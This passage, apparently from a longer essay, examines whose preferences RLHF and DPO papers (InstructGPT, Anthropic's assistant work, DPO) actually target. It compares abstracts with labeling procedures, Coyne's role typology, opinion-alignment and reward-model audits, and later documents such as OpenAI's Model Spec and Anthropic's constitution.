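The charter is the easiest to defend. A company can try to benefit people without having them label its data, just as a doctor can act in a patient's interests without asking the patient to choose the treatment. The August 2022 post is about training, so readers may ask whose values OpenAI meant. OpenAI acknowledged in the post that somebody has to decide to whom AI systems should be aligned, and listed this among several social and technical challenges outside its main technical plan.

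OpenAI could also have pointed to a much larger source of human values, the text its models learn from. According to the news site The Decoder, the company said that large language models contain "a lot of knowledge and information about human values". That is plausible, since a huge number of people wrote the text, but it also records cruelty and prejudice. Labelers or written principles still have to determine which of the values in it the model acts on.

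There is still a good case for a broad target, because chatbots affect people who never use them. Anthropic tested its assistant with a request for ways to poison a girlfriend, and the assistant declined to help. A lab that aims only to satisfy users has no reason to protect the girlfriend, and a lab that aims to satisfy its labelers has one only if they happen to care about her. If the target is human values, her interests are part of it. Critics can also hold a lab to that target, since using an unrepresentative group of labelers is a failure if the lab promised human values but not if it promised only to satisfy its labelers.

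For many requests, such as one for help planning a bank robbery, the choice of labelers matters as little as it did for most of InstructGPT's prompts. Bai and colleagues argued that their workers' common sense was enough to explore the technical question of whether training can make a model more helpful and harmless, and for requests like these that seems right.

None of these projects drew a sample of the public, so their data cannot show what people in general want where they disagree. Choosing so few workers at random would not have solved this. If 5% of the public holds some view, there is a 36% chance that nobody in a random group of 20 holds it. On a question that splits the public evenly, the share of such a group on one side would typically be off by about 11 points, compared with less than 2 for a group of 1,000. Anthropic's selection probably made the problem worse, since it favored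 people who wrote well, lived in the US and had time for thousands of comparisons.

Coyne argues that labelers can plausibly have authority over a system only if they are a random or representative selection of the population. The designers also probably have to agree to be bound by the labelers' decisions. Anthropic's workers met neither condition, and the researchers never suggested that they did. Bai and colleagues wrote that they had avoided the question of how deployed AI models should behave, and that researchers alone should not answer it. They suggested that an independent organization with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could create a dataset of preferences and give a larger set of people a say in it. They contrasted this with the existing situation, in which private companies decide "in an opaque manner" under structures that give power to people with a financial interest.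 Their proposal could meet both of Coyne's conditions only if the organization asked a representative group and AI companies agreed to train on the answers.

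## How candid the statements were

Researchers can leave readers unsure whose preferences they are targeting, without writing anything false, by never naming the group or by naming it only in an appendix. Bai and colleagues objected to companies deciding opaquely how AI models behave, and research papers are one of the few places where outsiders can see what a lab decided.

Five questions help to compare the papers:

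- Do the researchers name the people whose preferences they are training for?
- Does the labeling procedure fit what they wrote?
- What do they call those people in the abstract, the part that most readers see?
- Do they report how often people disagreed?
- Do they describe the labelers?

| Paper | Names the group? | Procedure fits? | Wording in the abstract | Disagreement | Labelers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
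| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Loosely, as one "human overseer" | Mostly | "(non-expert) human preferences" | In words, without rates | No survey |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Loosely, as "we" | Poorly | "human labelers" | Several rates | No survey |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Yes, the researchers | Closely | "human preferences" | Several rates | Survey of 21 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Yes, mostly labelers and researchers | Fits the introduction better than the abstract | "user intent" | Rates for two groups of labelers | Survey of 19 |
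| Bai and colleagues, April 2022 | Yes, crowdworkers | Mostly | No group | One rate, with researchers | Surveys of 143 |

Later papers described their labelers more fully, but their abstracts did not become more exact. The 2017 abstract at least describes the people giving feedback as non-experts, while the abstracts of the 2020 summarization study and InstructGPT do not specify whose standard decided which output was better.

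Researchers could be candid about their target even when their procedure fit it poorly. Ziegler's labelers rewarded copying, which the researchers had not wanted, but the team warned in the abstract that the model's good ratings might come from simple rules of thumb that labelers relied on. Stiennon's labelers followed the researchers' judgement much more closely, but the team explained only in the body of the paper that this judgement was the goal.

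### Abstracts and the pages behind them

The phrase "human preferences" in the 2020 abstract is accurate in the narrow sense that researchers and labelers are human. Summarization researchers often scored a model by its word overlap with a reference summary, and specialists could tell from the phrase that people's choices had replaced that kind of score. A reader from outside the field could easily take it as a claim about people in general.

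"User intent" is harder to defend because it refers to particular people who did none of the judging. In the abstract of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT researchers describe existing models as "not aligned with their users" and offer a way to align them. They say that labelers wrote demonstrations, then report that outputs from the smallest InstructGPT model "are preferred" to GPT-3's without saying who preferred them. In the introduction, the heading for the same result begins with "Labelers".

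The wording is imprecise again in the discussion, where the researchers write that the training made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did. That comparison is based on labelers' ratings of answers to other people's prompts.

The correction comes early, since the researchers name their specific group in the introduction and rule out any broader notion of "human values". They were also modest in the abstract, where they call the work an "avenue" and a "promising direction". But the abstract would have been exact with three more words, "labelers' judgement of user intent" instead of "user intent". The gap probably reflects the habit of describing a method by its purpose. It matters because people who read only the abstract learn the method's purpose but not its procedure.

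### Two versions of the InstructGPT paper

The version that OpenAI posted in March 2022 has a section of about 600 words in its main text titled "Who are we aligning to?" (5.2). The researchers first note that the literature often frames alignment in terms of "human preferences" or "human values", and then describe their own target much more narrowly.

The version in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has no such section in its main text. Its Section 5.2 covers limitations. The researchers refer readers to Appendix G.2 twice, in the introduction and at the end of the discussion.

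| Point | March 2022 version | NeurIPS main text |
|---|---|---|
| The model follows a specific group's preferences | Introduction | Introduction |
| The labelers do not represent everyone affected | Limitations | Limitations |
| Four caveats about labelers, researchers and customers | Section 5.2 | Pointer to Appendix G.2 |
| Labelers may misjudge what a user wanted | Evaluation section | Absent |
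| Labelers put helpfulness first in training | Data section | Absent |
| Most comparisons had only one labeler | Limitations | Absent |
| Prompts came from OpenAI's own customers | Throughout | "a commercial language model API" |

The last row shows a small change in wording that removes a distinction. In the March version, the researchers refer to "customers" and to those customers' end users, whose interests may differ. In the NeurIPS main text, they call the people who sent prompts "users", so a reader has no reason to ask whether the person paying for the model and the person talking to it want the same thing. The change is probably a by-product of anonymous review, since reviewers could have identified OpenAI from the name of its API.

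There is an innocent explanation for the rest too. NeurIPS limits the length of the main text, which here ends on the tenth page, including acknowledgements. The researchers also moved or cut most of the details about the dataset, a long list of open questions and many sample outputs. They kept the sentence in the introduction that names labelers and researchers, and they closed the discussion by calling the question of whom the models are aligned to "extremely important". People who wanted to hide the matter would hardly have done that, and the longer version had already been public for months.

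Even with a page limit, the researchers chose what to keep. They kept a summary of the lessons for alignment research, including that the training was cheap compared with building GPT-3, and moved the caveats to the supplementary material. A reader of the proceedings has to look there to learn that the researchers' own preferences had guided the labelers and that nobody involved was claiming to be the right source of preferences. Two sentences in the main text could have covered both points.

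The conference version is more open in one respect, because the checklist that NeurIPS asks researchers to complete shows what they left out. OpenAI's team answered "No" when asked whether they had included the full labeling instructions, the data and code needed to reproduce the main results, or the labelers' estimated hourly pay. In place of a pay figure, they cited a satisfaction survey in which 17 of 19 labelers agreed that the pay was fair.

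### Coyne's test of consistency

Coyne offers a stricter test: comparing the role that researchers describe for labelers with the procedure they used. He distinguishes three roles (extending the designers' judgement, supplying evidence, and exercising authority), and each calls for a different procedure.

If labelers apply the designers' judgement on their behalf, the lab can treat disagreement as noise and overrule a labeler whenever it likes. If labelers supply evidence about facts, the lab should look for expertise, and agreement between labelers is a good sign. If they supply evidence about what a community believes, the lab can use a representative group or people who are unusually good at judging what others think, and it should expect disagreement and record how opinion divides.

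Coyne sorts the early papers as follows:

- **Extension:** Ziegler and colleagues, Stiennon and colleagues, and InstructGPT.
- **Evidence:** Bai and colleagues (April 2022), and DeepMind's Sparrow.
- **Authority:** neither OpenAI, Anthropic nor DeepMind. His examples are two academic projects. One is a 2022 method called "jury learning", which lets the person using a classifier choose which groups' labels should decide its output. The other is a 2024 method that gives priority to the groups a model serves worst.

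He does not discuss the 2017 paper. The term "extension" would fit most of it, since the contractors were conveying a goal that the researchers had written down.

His evidence for classifying InstructGPT as extension is a sentence from "Who are we aligning to?" in which the researchers write that they are aligning to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Coyne takes this as a direct statement that the labelers stood in for the researchers. (His reference is to the NeurIPS publication, whose main text does not contain the sentence.)

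That sentence is the second of the four caveats. The first is about the labelers, "who directly produce the data", and the third is about OpenAI's customers. The researchers introduce all four by describing their target as labelers' preferences, which the instructions and other things had influenced. Influencing people's preferences is less than replacing them with your own. A critic who quoted only the first caveat could have classified the paper as evidence about what labelers want.

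The procedure still partly supports Coyne's classification, since the screening test, the instructions and the chat room all suit extension. But extension describes how OpenAI chose the labelers better than it describes what they then did. Putting helpfulness first in training fits extension less well, and so does asking labelers to infer what a stranger meant, because a labeler who does that supplies evidence about a fact.

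Coyne's other classifications vary in how well they fit. Extension fits the 2020 summarization study best, since the researchers said their own judgement was the goal. It also fits what the researchers intended in the 2019 study, although Scale AI only sometimes checked labelers against them. Coyne puts Sparrow under evidence because raters had to decide whether a reply broke a rule. For Constitutional AI, however, he counts writing the principles as extension and applying them as something else. DeepMind's researchers wrote Sparrow's rules, so by the same reasoning Sparrow is a mixture too.

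#### Self-defeat

Coyne uses "self-defeat" for a procedure in which one feature undermines another. He calls both of his examples from the early papers minor. In one, OpenAI tested candidates on spotting sensitive speech and asked which groups' sensitivities they could recognize. He thinks this suggests evidence, though the rest of the project is devoted to extension.

The first half of that example fails because the researchers scored the sensitive-speech test against their own labels, which makes it a test for extension. The question about groups fits evidence better, but Coyne allows an exception that seems to cover it. Designers who want their system to follow a community's standards can reasonably choose labelers who know those standards. OpenAI's researchers had an aim of this kind, so the more serious inconsistency is between that aim and scoring the test against their own labels.

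Coyne's other example, Anthropic's chat room, is stronger, since the researchers who discussed hard cases there also wanted their workers' independent judgement. He grants that the chat room may have been necessary to run the project.

Coyne describes a related fault, "fragmentation", in which vague instructions leave each labeler to guess whose standard to apply. He quotes OpenAI's instruction to ensure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" and argues that a labeler would not know whether to follow company policy, community standards or personal opinion. But the instructions also define each of the three words with examples and explain what to do when the three conflict. All 19 labelers who answered OpenAI's survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. However, fewer than half of the labelers answered, and people can understand a task without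 asking whose standard it applies. Coyne is right about borderline cases, where the instructions told labelers to consider which answer they would rather receive themselves.

#### Misattribution

Coyne uses the term "misattribution" for public descriptions that contradict each other or do not match the procedure. This is the charge that comes closest to alleging a lack of candor. He worries about labs that claim to have deferred to experts or the public while keeping most of the control. If a model then does harm, the labelers seem responsible, although most of the responsibility still lies with the lab. He compares this to what the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham call "agency laundering".

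Coyne names no early paper as a case of misattribution, though he expects many cases of self-defeat to qualify. The InstructGPT abstract is a plausible candidate, because he classifies the labelers as extending the researchers' judgement, while a reader of the abstract would think the target was the users' wishes. But in the sentence he quotes from the same paper, the researchers claim the influence as theirs, which counts against laundering. The charge therefore fits the abstract alone much better than the whole paper.

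Coyne thinks extension is often the right choice for matters of style, where a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks, and he notes that it keeps responsibility with the developers. He prefers authority for political controversies and evidence for offensiveness and factual accuracy. His main recommendation is to use a separate procedure for each kind of question. InstructGPT's labelers gave one overall ranking covering all of them, so no single description of their role could have been entirely accurate.

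### Whose opinions the trained models reflect

Comparing a paper's statements with its procedure doesn't show whose views the model ended up with. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) measured this directly in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, using 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls on subjects such as guns, privacy and religion. Thousands of Americans had taken each poll, so the researchers knew how each of 60 demographic groups had answered every question.

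They put the same questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, an Israeli company. They recorded the probability that each model gave to each answer, left out refusals, and compared the result with each group's answers. For a question with $N$ options, the score is

$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

where $W$ is the least distance that probability has to move along the scale of answers to turn the model's distribution into the group's. Averaged over questions, a score of 1 is a perfect match.

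The measure rewards a model for matching the distribution of a group's opinions, including the less popular ones. Suppose a question has two options and a group divides 60 to 40. A model that gives the majority's answer with 99% probability scores 0.61, and a model that is evenly split scores 0.90. So a model that leans heavily towards a group's majority view can score worse than one that doesn't lean either way.

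None of the nine models represented the US public well. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the general population than any model was, and most models were about as far from it as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Some of the scores for particular groups were:

| Model | Very conservative | Moderate | Liberal | Income under $30,000 | Income $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
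| davinci (no human feedback) | 0.772 | 0.792 | 0.774 | 0.801 | 0.777 |
| text-davinci-001 | 0.697 | 0.716 | 0.715 | 0.716 | 0.710 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.734 | 0.763 | 0.767 | 0.758 | 0.764 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.661 | 0.705 | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.708 |

Santurkar and colleagues concluded that models without human feedback were closest to moderate and lower-income people, while OpenAI's feedback-trained models moved towards liberal, wealthy, well-educated and less religious people. The table supports this for text-davinci-003 and, more weakly, for text-davinci-002, where the lowest and highest income groups differ by only 0.006. But text-davinci-001 was still closest to moderates and people with the lowest incomes, and AI21's feedback-trained model also behaved much like the models without human feedback.

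Compared with davinci, text-davinci-003 moved away from every group in the table. Its score fell by 0.111 for very conservative people and by 0.053 for liberals, so it moved towards liberals only in relative terms. One reason is that it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, as when it expressed near-total approval of Joe Biden. Santurkar and colleagues found that it had collapsed to the most common views of liberals and moderates. This fits the theory of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which predicts that strong optimization can turn a modest majority among labelers into near-certainty.

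#### Do the opinions match the labelers?

Santurkar's team wrote that the groups closest to OpenAI's feedback-trained models "line up with" the labelers the InstructGPT researchers had described. Much of this comparison cannot be checked, because the InstructGPT survey covered gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not income, politics or religion. Education is the only one of the four traits the models seemed to favor that can be compared, and it does match, since most of the labelers who responded had a degree.

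The lack of older labelers is at best an incomplete explanation for why the models represented people over 65 poorly. No respondent was 65 or older, but the models that had never learned from labelers also represented this group poorly.

Nationality further complicates the comparison, because few of the respondents were American and Santurkar's groups consist entirely of people in the US. A Filipino labeler's views on gun control or the US president may not resemble those of any American group. The match on religion looks doubtful because many respondents were Filipino or Bangladeshi and most people in both countries are religious, although nobody asked these labelers about their religion.

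Santurkar and colleagues cautioned in a footnote that they could not conclude they had recovered the labelers' views, because OpenAI had not disclosed the data or labelers used for its production models. Their results also came from multiple-choice questions, and they left open whether the models would show the same leanings in conversation. On religious topics, even the models that were liberal overall gave conservative answers.

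### Audits of reward models

Later researchers tested reward models, which are one step closer to the labelers' choices. Yang used seven open-source reward models to score every answer to public-opinion questions, then converted the scores into probabilities. On average, the seven models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. Santurkar's team found nearly the opposite for OpenAI's models, which best matched a well-educated group.

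The two results can both be right, because the reward models came from different developers who used different data. The order of groups from best to worst matched was fairly similar across Yang's models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean identical orderings). The correlation was 0.91 for income groups but 0.42 for education groups, so the finding about education is less secure than a similar finding about income would be. The overall match with people varied much more by model than by group. Among participants in Kirk's PRISM study, the overall score ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across reward models.

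Some of these differences do not come from the labelers. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports substantial differences between reward models trained for similar purposes, as well as bias towards certain identity groups that may be an unintended result of training for harmlessness. A reward model could therefore generalize badly from its labelers' choices and acquire a prejudice that none of them held.

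Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced one such difference to the existing language models that developers usually build reward models from. They examined ten leading reward models built on either Llama, from Meta, or Gemma, from Google. They asked each one 54 variations on questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked possible answers by the scores it gave them.

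The Llama-based models favored words about individual achievement, such as "success", more than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models favored words about relationships, such as "love". On average, five of the Gemma-based models' ten highest-scoring words were about relationships and none were about achievement, compared with 3.67 and 2.33 for the Llama-based models. One developer used the same preference data for a model of each kind, and the Llama-based one still scored "Freedom" highest, while the Gemma-based one scored "Love" highest.

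Christian's team found the same contrast in the original language models, before any training on preferences. They then trained their own reward models on identical data and found the difference "surprisingly durable". The effect was of medium size, and single-word answers are very different from opinions about abortion. But the result makes it hard to attribute a model's values directly to its labelers.

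At the start of "Who are we aligning to?", OpenAI's researchers had already written that a model's behavior depends on the underlying model and its training data, the feedback data, and the method used. Their four caveats covered only the feedback data, and they had built InstructGPT's reward model from a version of GPT-3. Anyone who treats Santurkar's results as a description of 40 contractors is therefore making a stronger claim than the researchers made.

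### Opinion surveys and honesty

A model's opinions are weak evidence about whether the people who trained it were honest. If text-davinci-003 had matched the American public perfectly, the InstructGPT researchers would still have been right to write that they had trained on a small group, since the match could have been luck or a product of the pretraining text. If a survey of the labelers had shown that the model disagreed with them about politics, the researchers could still have reported their target sincerely, because few of the prompts asked for opinions.

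Surveys of models also came after the papers were written. The InstructGPT researchers finished writing in early 2022, and some of the models Santurkar's team tested came later and were trained on unpublished data. Honesty depends on what the researchers knew when they wrote and whether they told readers what mattered.

The published evidence on candor is mixed. Ziegler's team reported that their labelers had learned the wrong standard, Bai's team reported an agreement rate that they called poor, and OpenAI's researchers disclosed that the company's own employees had seeded the customer waitlist. These admissions did not make the work look better, and outsiders could hardly have discovered the facts themselves. But the broadest descriptions of whose preferences were targeted kept appearing in the most prominent places, even after the researchers clearly knew that narrower ones were more accurate.

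Outsiders could learn more from the labels than from the models. Stiennon's team released comparisons that show which labeler made each choice, so other researchers can check how much individual labelers differed. OpenAI released nothing comparable for InstructGPT. Without the full training instructions and the labelers' individual choices, readers have to trust the researchers' account of their own influence.

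## How feedback came to be described as alignment

OpenAI trained InstructGPT for customers to use, and its researchers presented the training as alignment research. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* called the usual objective of a language model, predicting the next word of a web page, "misaligned" because it differs from the objective of following instructions helpfully and safely. By that definition, nearly every large language model of the time was misaligned, and any training that got a model to follow instructions counted as an alignment technique.

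The InstructGPT researchers' use of "alignment" fits the 2018 definition they had borrowed from Leike and colleagues, which concerns agents that act on a user's intentions. They also used the word in "alignment tax", their name for the measurable loss in performance that came with aligning a model. After feedback training, their model did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including answering questions about a passage and translating French into English. They reduced this loss by mixing in training steps that made the model better at predicting GPT-3's original training text, and labelers liked the resulting model just as much.

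The researchers worried about the tax because developers may not adopt a technique that makes their models worse, which could leave more capable future systems unaligned. They therefore called their results good news for RLHF as a "low-tax alignment technique". The argument is reasonable, but a company selling access to the model would have wanted to fix the losses whatever it thought about alignment. To call the tax low, the researchers also had to compare what the model lost on the tests with what it gained. It mainly gained higher ratings from labelers, so "alignment" in this comparison meant the preferences of the specific group of people named in the paper's introduction.

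In one passage, "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" refers to alignment without saying whose preferences it means. InstructGPT could sometimes follow instructions about computer code or in languages other than English, although its training data contained few examples of either, and the paper says the models "retain some alignment" on such tasks. "Alignment" here means little more than following instructions.

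"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", the InstructGPT paper, distinguishes alignment research from ordinary fine-tuning in a footnote. Companies commonly fine-tune models on human data before deploying them, it says, but do so to get good performance on a specific use case, "rather than advancing the alignment of general-purpose ML models". This distinction depends on the purpose of the work, which outsiders can't easily check, and InstructGPT had both a research purpose and a product purpose. OpenAI announced in January 2022 that it had applied its alignment research to its product for the first time. In the same announcement, it suggested thinking of the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts, which could equally describe product engineering.

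Alignment research had mostly been theoretical or confined to small artificial settings and public datasets. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (2022) argued that working on a product with paying customers would show the researchers how well their techniques worked and where they fell short. It also said that their models were neither fully aligned nor fully safe.

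### A simpler method and a shorter description

The next widely used method dropped the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same theoretical optimum as RLHF. At that optimum, the probability $\pi(y)$ that the trained model gives answer $y$ to a prompt is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

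where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the starting model's probability, $r(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Turning the formula around gives the reward in terms of the two models:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \text{a constant for that prompt}$$

The constant is hard to calculate. But the preference formula that RLHF uses depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels:

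$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}\right)}$$

In direct preference optimization (DPO), developers adjust the language model directly until its own probabilities make the labelers' recorded choices as likely as possible. DPO needs no reinforcement learning, so training takes less compute and is more stable.

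DPO also leaves open whose preferences to satisfy, because its formula still has no term for the person who chose. In the earlier invented example, where six of ten labelers prefer the concise answer, the optimum at $\beta = 0.05$ again favors that answer by about 3,300 to 1. At $\beta = 1$ the ratio would be 6 to 4, the same as the labelers' split. So an engineer who changes $\beta$ also changes how strongly the model favors the majority's answer. Rafailov's team tried values from 0.05 to 5 in one experiment, as a setting for how conservative the training should be.

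They wrote of "the human preference distribution" and of training a model to satisfy "human preferences", without saying which humans. They had collected none of the human comparisons themselves, and for movie reviews they used a program to make the choices:

| Task | Who made the comparisons | What the people who collected them had said |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | OpenAI's labelers, from the 2020 study | The goal was good summaries "according to our judgments" |
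| Replies in a conversation | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Workers could interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit |
| Positive movie reviews | A program that detects positive sentiment | No people involved |

Stiennon's team said it was targeting the researchers' preferences, while Anthropic said it was targeting the crowdworkers'. The DPO paper, by Rafailov and colleagues, described both as human preferences. It credited both groups for the data, so a reader could look up the earlier descriptions, but would first need to suspect that they mattered.

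In an appendix, Rafailov's team uses "GT", for ground truth, to label the reply that Anthropic's crowdworker chose. One example asks for 7 plus 2, and the ground truth is "11". The team points out that this answer is wrong, and the worker may have picked it because the other reply was worse. Still, the label shows how one worker's choice can come to be treated as the correct answer once it enters a dataset.

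#### Who judged the results

Rafailov's team used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, in place of human judges for most of their main comparisons. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over the Reddit posters' own about 61% of the time, and those of a model trained with RLHF 57% of the time.

"Direct Preference Optimization" (DPO) recruited 25 volunteers to check GPT-4's judgments of summaries, and analyzed the answers of 24. All were Stanford students, recent graduates or visitors, mostly in computer science. They chose DPO's summaries over the RLHF model's 58% of the time. On these pairs, two volunteers agreed with each other 65% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with a volunteer 67% of the time.

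GPT-4's verdict also depended on the wording of the question. It chose DPO's summaries in 47% of the same comparisons when asked only which summary better covered the important points, and in 54% when asked to consider concision too. The researchers used the second wording because GPT-4 otherwise tended to choose longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. That was sensible, but it changed which method came out ahead, and the people GPT-4 was meant to match were two dozen volunteers from one university.

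None of this undermines the main result from Rafailov's team, which is about algorithms. When comparing how well two methods fit a set of choices, it hardly matters whose choices they are, so a caveat about representativeness might have seemed out of place. But the team also described learning from preferences as a framework for training "capable, aligned language models", and for that claim it does matter whose preferences the models learned.

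Some later teaching material is even less precise. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization (2025)* explains DPO as training a model to "satisfy human preferences". *Foundations of Large Language Models (2025)* introduces it as an "alternative alignment method" that works from "user preferences". The word "user" changes the meaning, since the preferences in the datasets DPO first used came from paid labelers, some of whom compared summaries of posts other people had written.

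### Whose preferences 95 papers collected

A handful of papers can't show how common this was. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, looked at many more. (Kirk later led the PRISM study of participants from 75 countries.) They searched two large collections of papers for titles with at least two of a list of keywords, such as "alignment", "human", "value" and "feedback", then followed up the references. This gave them 95 papers, of which 72 trained models to produce text that people prefer or value. Fifty of the 72 used large language models, and most of the findings concern those 50:

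- Almost all used crowdworkers for training, evaluation or both.
- Most employed fewer than 100 people. In one OpenAI project, on a model that browsed the web to answer questions, five people provided half of the feedback.
- At least 13 relied on their own researchers for some of the work, such as writing the principles, the example conversations or the test questions.
- Only nine documented their workers well, for instance with a demographic breakdown. InstructGPT, the 2020 summarization study, Anthropic's assistant and Sparrow were among the nine.

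The early papers that this account has criticized for vague abstracts were therefore better documented than most. According to the review, most researchers published less about their labelers than OpenAI and Anthropic did, which partly answers the possible objection that the two companies should have said more because everyone else did.

Kirk and colleagues described the workers as overwhelmingly English-speaking, based in the US, aged 25 to 34 and holding Master's degrees. This description is somewhat uncertain, because few of the papers gave enough detail to support it, and few of the InstructGPT labelers who answered OpenAI's survey were American. The evidence that there were few workers is stronger.

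Kirk's team sorted the motives in the 50 papers into two rough groups. Some researchers wanted value alignment, which they often described in terms such as less "immoral" text or a positive impact on society, and they mostly assumed that the values were universal. Others had practical aims, such as better summaries or more engaging conversation, and pursued what humans prefer without much discussion of whether humans agree with each other. Kirk's team found that many papers mixed the two. They thought InstructGPT's distinction between explicit and implicit intentions amounted to the same split, with helpfulness on one side and honesty and harmlessness on the other.

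The term "empty signifiers", borrowed from Claude Lévi-Strauss and Ernesto Laclau, has been applied to words like "helpful" and "harmless", which almost everyone approves of but people understand differently. This helps explain how a caveat about whose preferences are meant can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. Few people object to a model that satisfies human preferences, so a reader has little reason to ask which humans.

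Twenty-two of the papers in the review date from 2014 to 2019 and used earlier kinds of models, mostly for translation and dialogue. Many adapted text to people's preferences, and a few collected feedback directly. None aimed at alignment with human values, although the search terms made such papers more likely to be found. Training on people's preferences therefore predates the vocabulary of value alignment, at least in research on language. The review doesn't show exactly when the change happened, because it excluded work on games and robots, which the 2017 paper on human preferences studied. Its automated search also stopped in February 2023, too early to include DPO or most of the research that followed ChatGPT.

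Kirk's team proposed that researchers state whether they want labelers to follow a fixed standard or give their own opinions, and attach an anonymous identifier to every judgment. OpenAI's labelers had in effect judged how good a summary was for its length. Kirk's team wrote that if "good" is a matter of opinion, the question should instead be how good the summary is for a particular person.

### Alignment strategy or engineering tool

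Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, challenged the label more directly without rejecting it. Their abstract opens by calling RLHF a technique for training AI systems "to align with human goals". But they described it as both a basic technique for studying alignment and a practical way to align deployed systems, and called for a critical look at how RLHF as an alignment strategy relates to RLHF as an engineering tool.

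A reward model that predicts the majority's choice is enough if a company wants answers that its raters like more. It can fail as a strategy for building a system that acts in line with the goals of the people it affects, because the outvoted people matter too. Casper's team pointed out that RLHF is usually formulated for a single human, and they called combining many people's feedback into one reward model without accounting for their differences "a fundamentally misspecified problem". They cited agreement rates of 63% to 77% from OpenAI's and Anthropic's papers as evidence that the differences are real. This evidence is weaker than they suggested, because the range mixes agreement between labelers with agreement between labelers and researchers, and some of the disagreement came from carelessness.

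Comparisons record which option someone prefers but not how strongly, so they can favor an option that is worth less on average. In an example from Casper's team, option A is always worth 1 to an evaluator. Option B is worth 10, but in 60% of cases the evaluator overlooks its value and counts it as 0. Comparisons then favor A by 60 to 40, although B's average value is four times A's even with the oversights. Casper's team described a single evaluator, but the result is the same if 40% of people care a great deal about B and 60% have no use for it.

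Casper's team divided RLHF's problems into tractable ones, which better practice could solve, and fundamental ones, which would require a method that is no longer RLHF. They listed choosing representative labelers as tractable, and representing a diverse society with a single reward function as fundamental. Recruiting more representative labelers, a reform people often propose, would therefore leave the second problem unsolved. A lab could replace its 40 contractors with a perfect cross-section of the public and still have one score, learned from choices in which the majority usually wins. Casper's team admitted that the boundary between the two categories is soft, and some remedies they discuss, such as modeling each evaluator separately, could be seen as versions of RLHF.

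OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that no system can satisfy everyone and describes the project as a first step. The main defense of calling RLHF alignment is that, as a first step, a flawed method used on real systems gives researchers something to improve. Casper and colleagues could accept nearly all of this defense, because they also called RLHF a basic technique for studying alignment.

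The remaining disagreement is over the label's effect when a company applies it to a product. If a lab says it has aligned a model with RLHF, a customer may think the lab has settled whose goals the model serves, when it has only made raters happier with the model's answers. Casper's team therefore asked companies to disclose how they select and train evaluators, how they choose examples, how consistent the raters are and whether the reward model treats disagreement as noise. The InstructGPT paper would meet most of these requests. In 2026, Coyne still found that the reasons for such choices in technical reports were "often partial, implicit, or left entirely unstated".

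### Later names for the target

In 2023, labs began to state outside their research papers whose wishes their models should follow. That February, less than three months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI published a post about how AI systems should behave and who should decide. OpenAI explained that human reviewers rated ChatGPT's possible answers under guidelines it wrote, and that it instructed them not to favor any political group. It also said it planned to let users customize the model within limits, and to ask the public about those limits and the default behavior. A year earlier, InstructGPT's researchers had similarly suggested models that adapt to different groups.

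In May 2024, OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, a document about how its models should behave. OpenAI intended it partly as guidance for the researchers and labelers who produce feedback data, so it is the closest available substitute for the full InstructGPT labeling instructions, which OpenAI had not released. The Model Spec gives priority first to rules that only OpenAI can set, then to instructions from developers who build products on the models, and then to instructions from users. Below these are defaults that developers and users can change.

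The ranking in OpenAI's Model Spec settles a conflict between customers and their end users that the InstructGPT researchers had left open. The developer's instructions generally win, but OpenAI's own rules protect users from some kinds of treatment, such as being manipulated against their interests. Readers can now look up this order instead of inferring it from a labeling procedure.

Deciding which instructions a model follows is also different from deciding whose taste it learns. A user who asks for a poem is near the bottom of the ranking but still gets a poem. The standard for a good poem depends on the training data, and we can learn little about that data from the ranking.

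In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to judge model answers and compared their views with the Model Spec. It reported that they mostly agreed with the document, and it changed some passages where they didn't. The survey reached far more people than any of the early surveys of labelers. OpenAI still chose the questions and decided which suggestions to adopt, so the participants, in Coyne's terms, supplied evidence but had no authority over the company.

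Anthropic moved in a similar direction from its 2022 list of principles. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution for its Claude models. The constitution distinguishes between Anthropic, operators who build products with Claude, and users, whom Claude should generally trust in that order. It also asks Claude to put safety and ethics ahead of helpfulness when they conflict, and to consider people outside the conversation. Anthropic still writes the standard itself, as OpenAI does, but it has replaced its 2021 phrase "aligned with human values" with a document that lets readers see which values the company considers good and argue with them.

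### When users' ratings entered the reward

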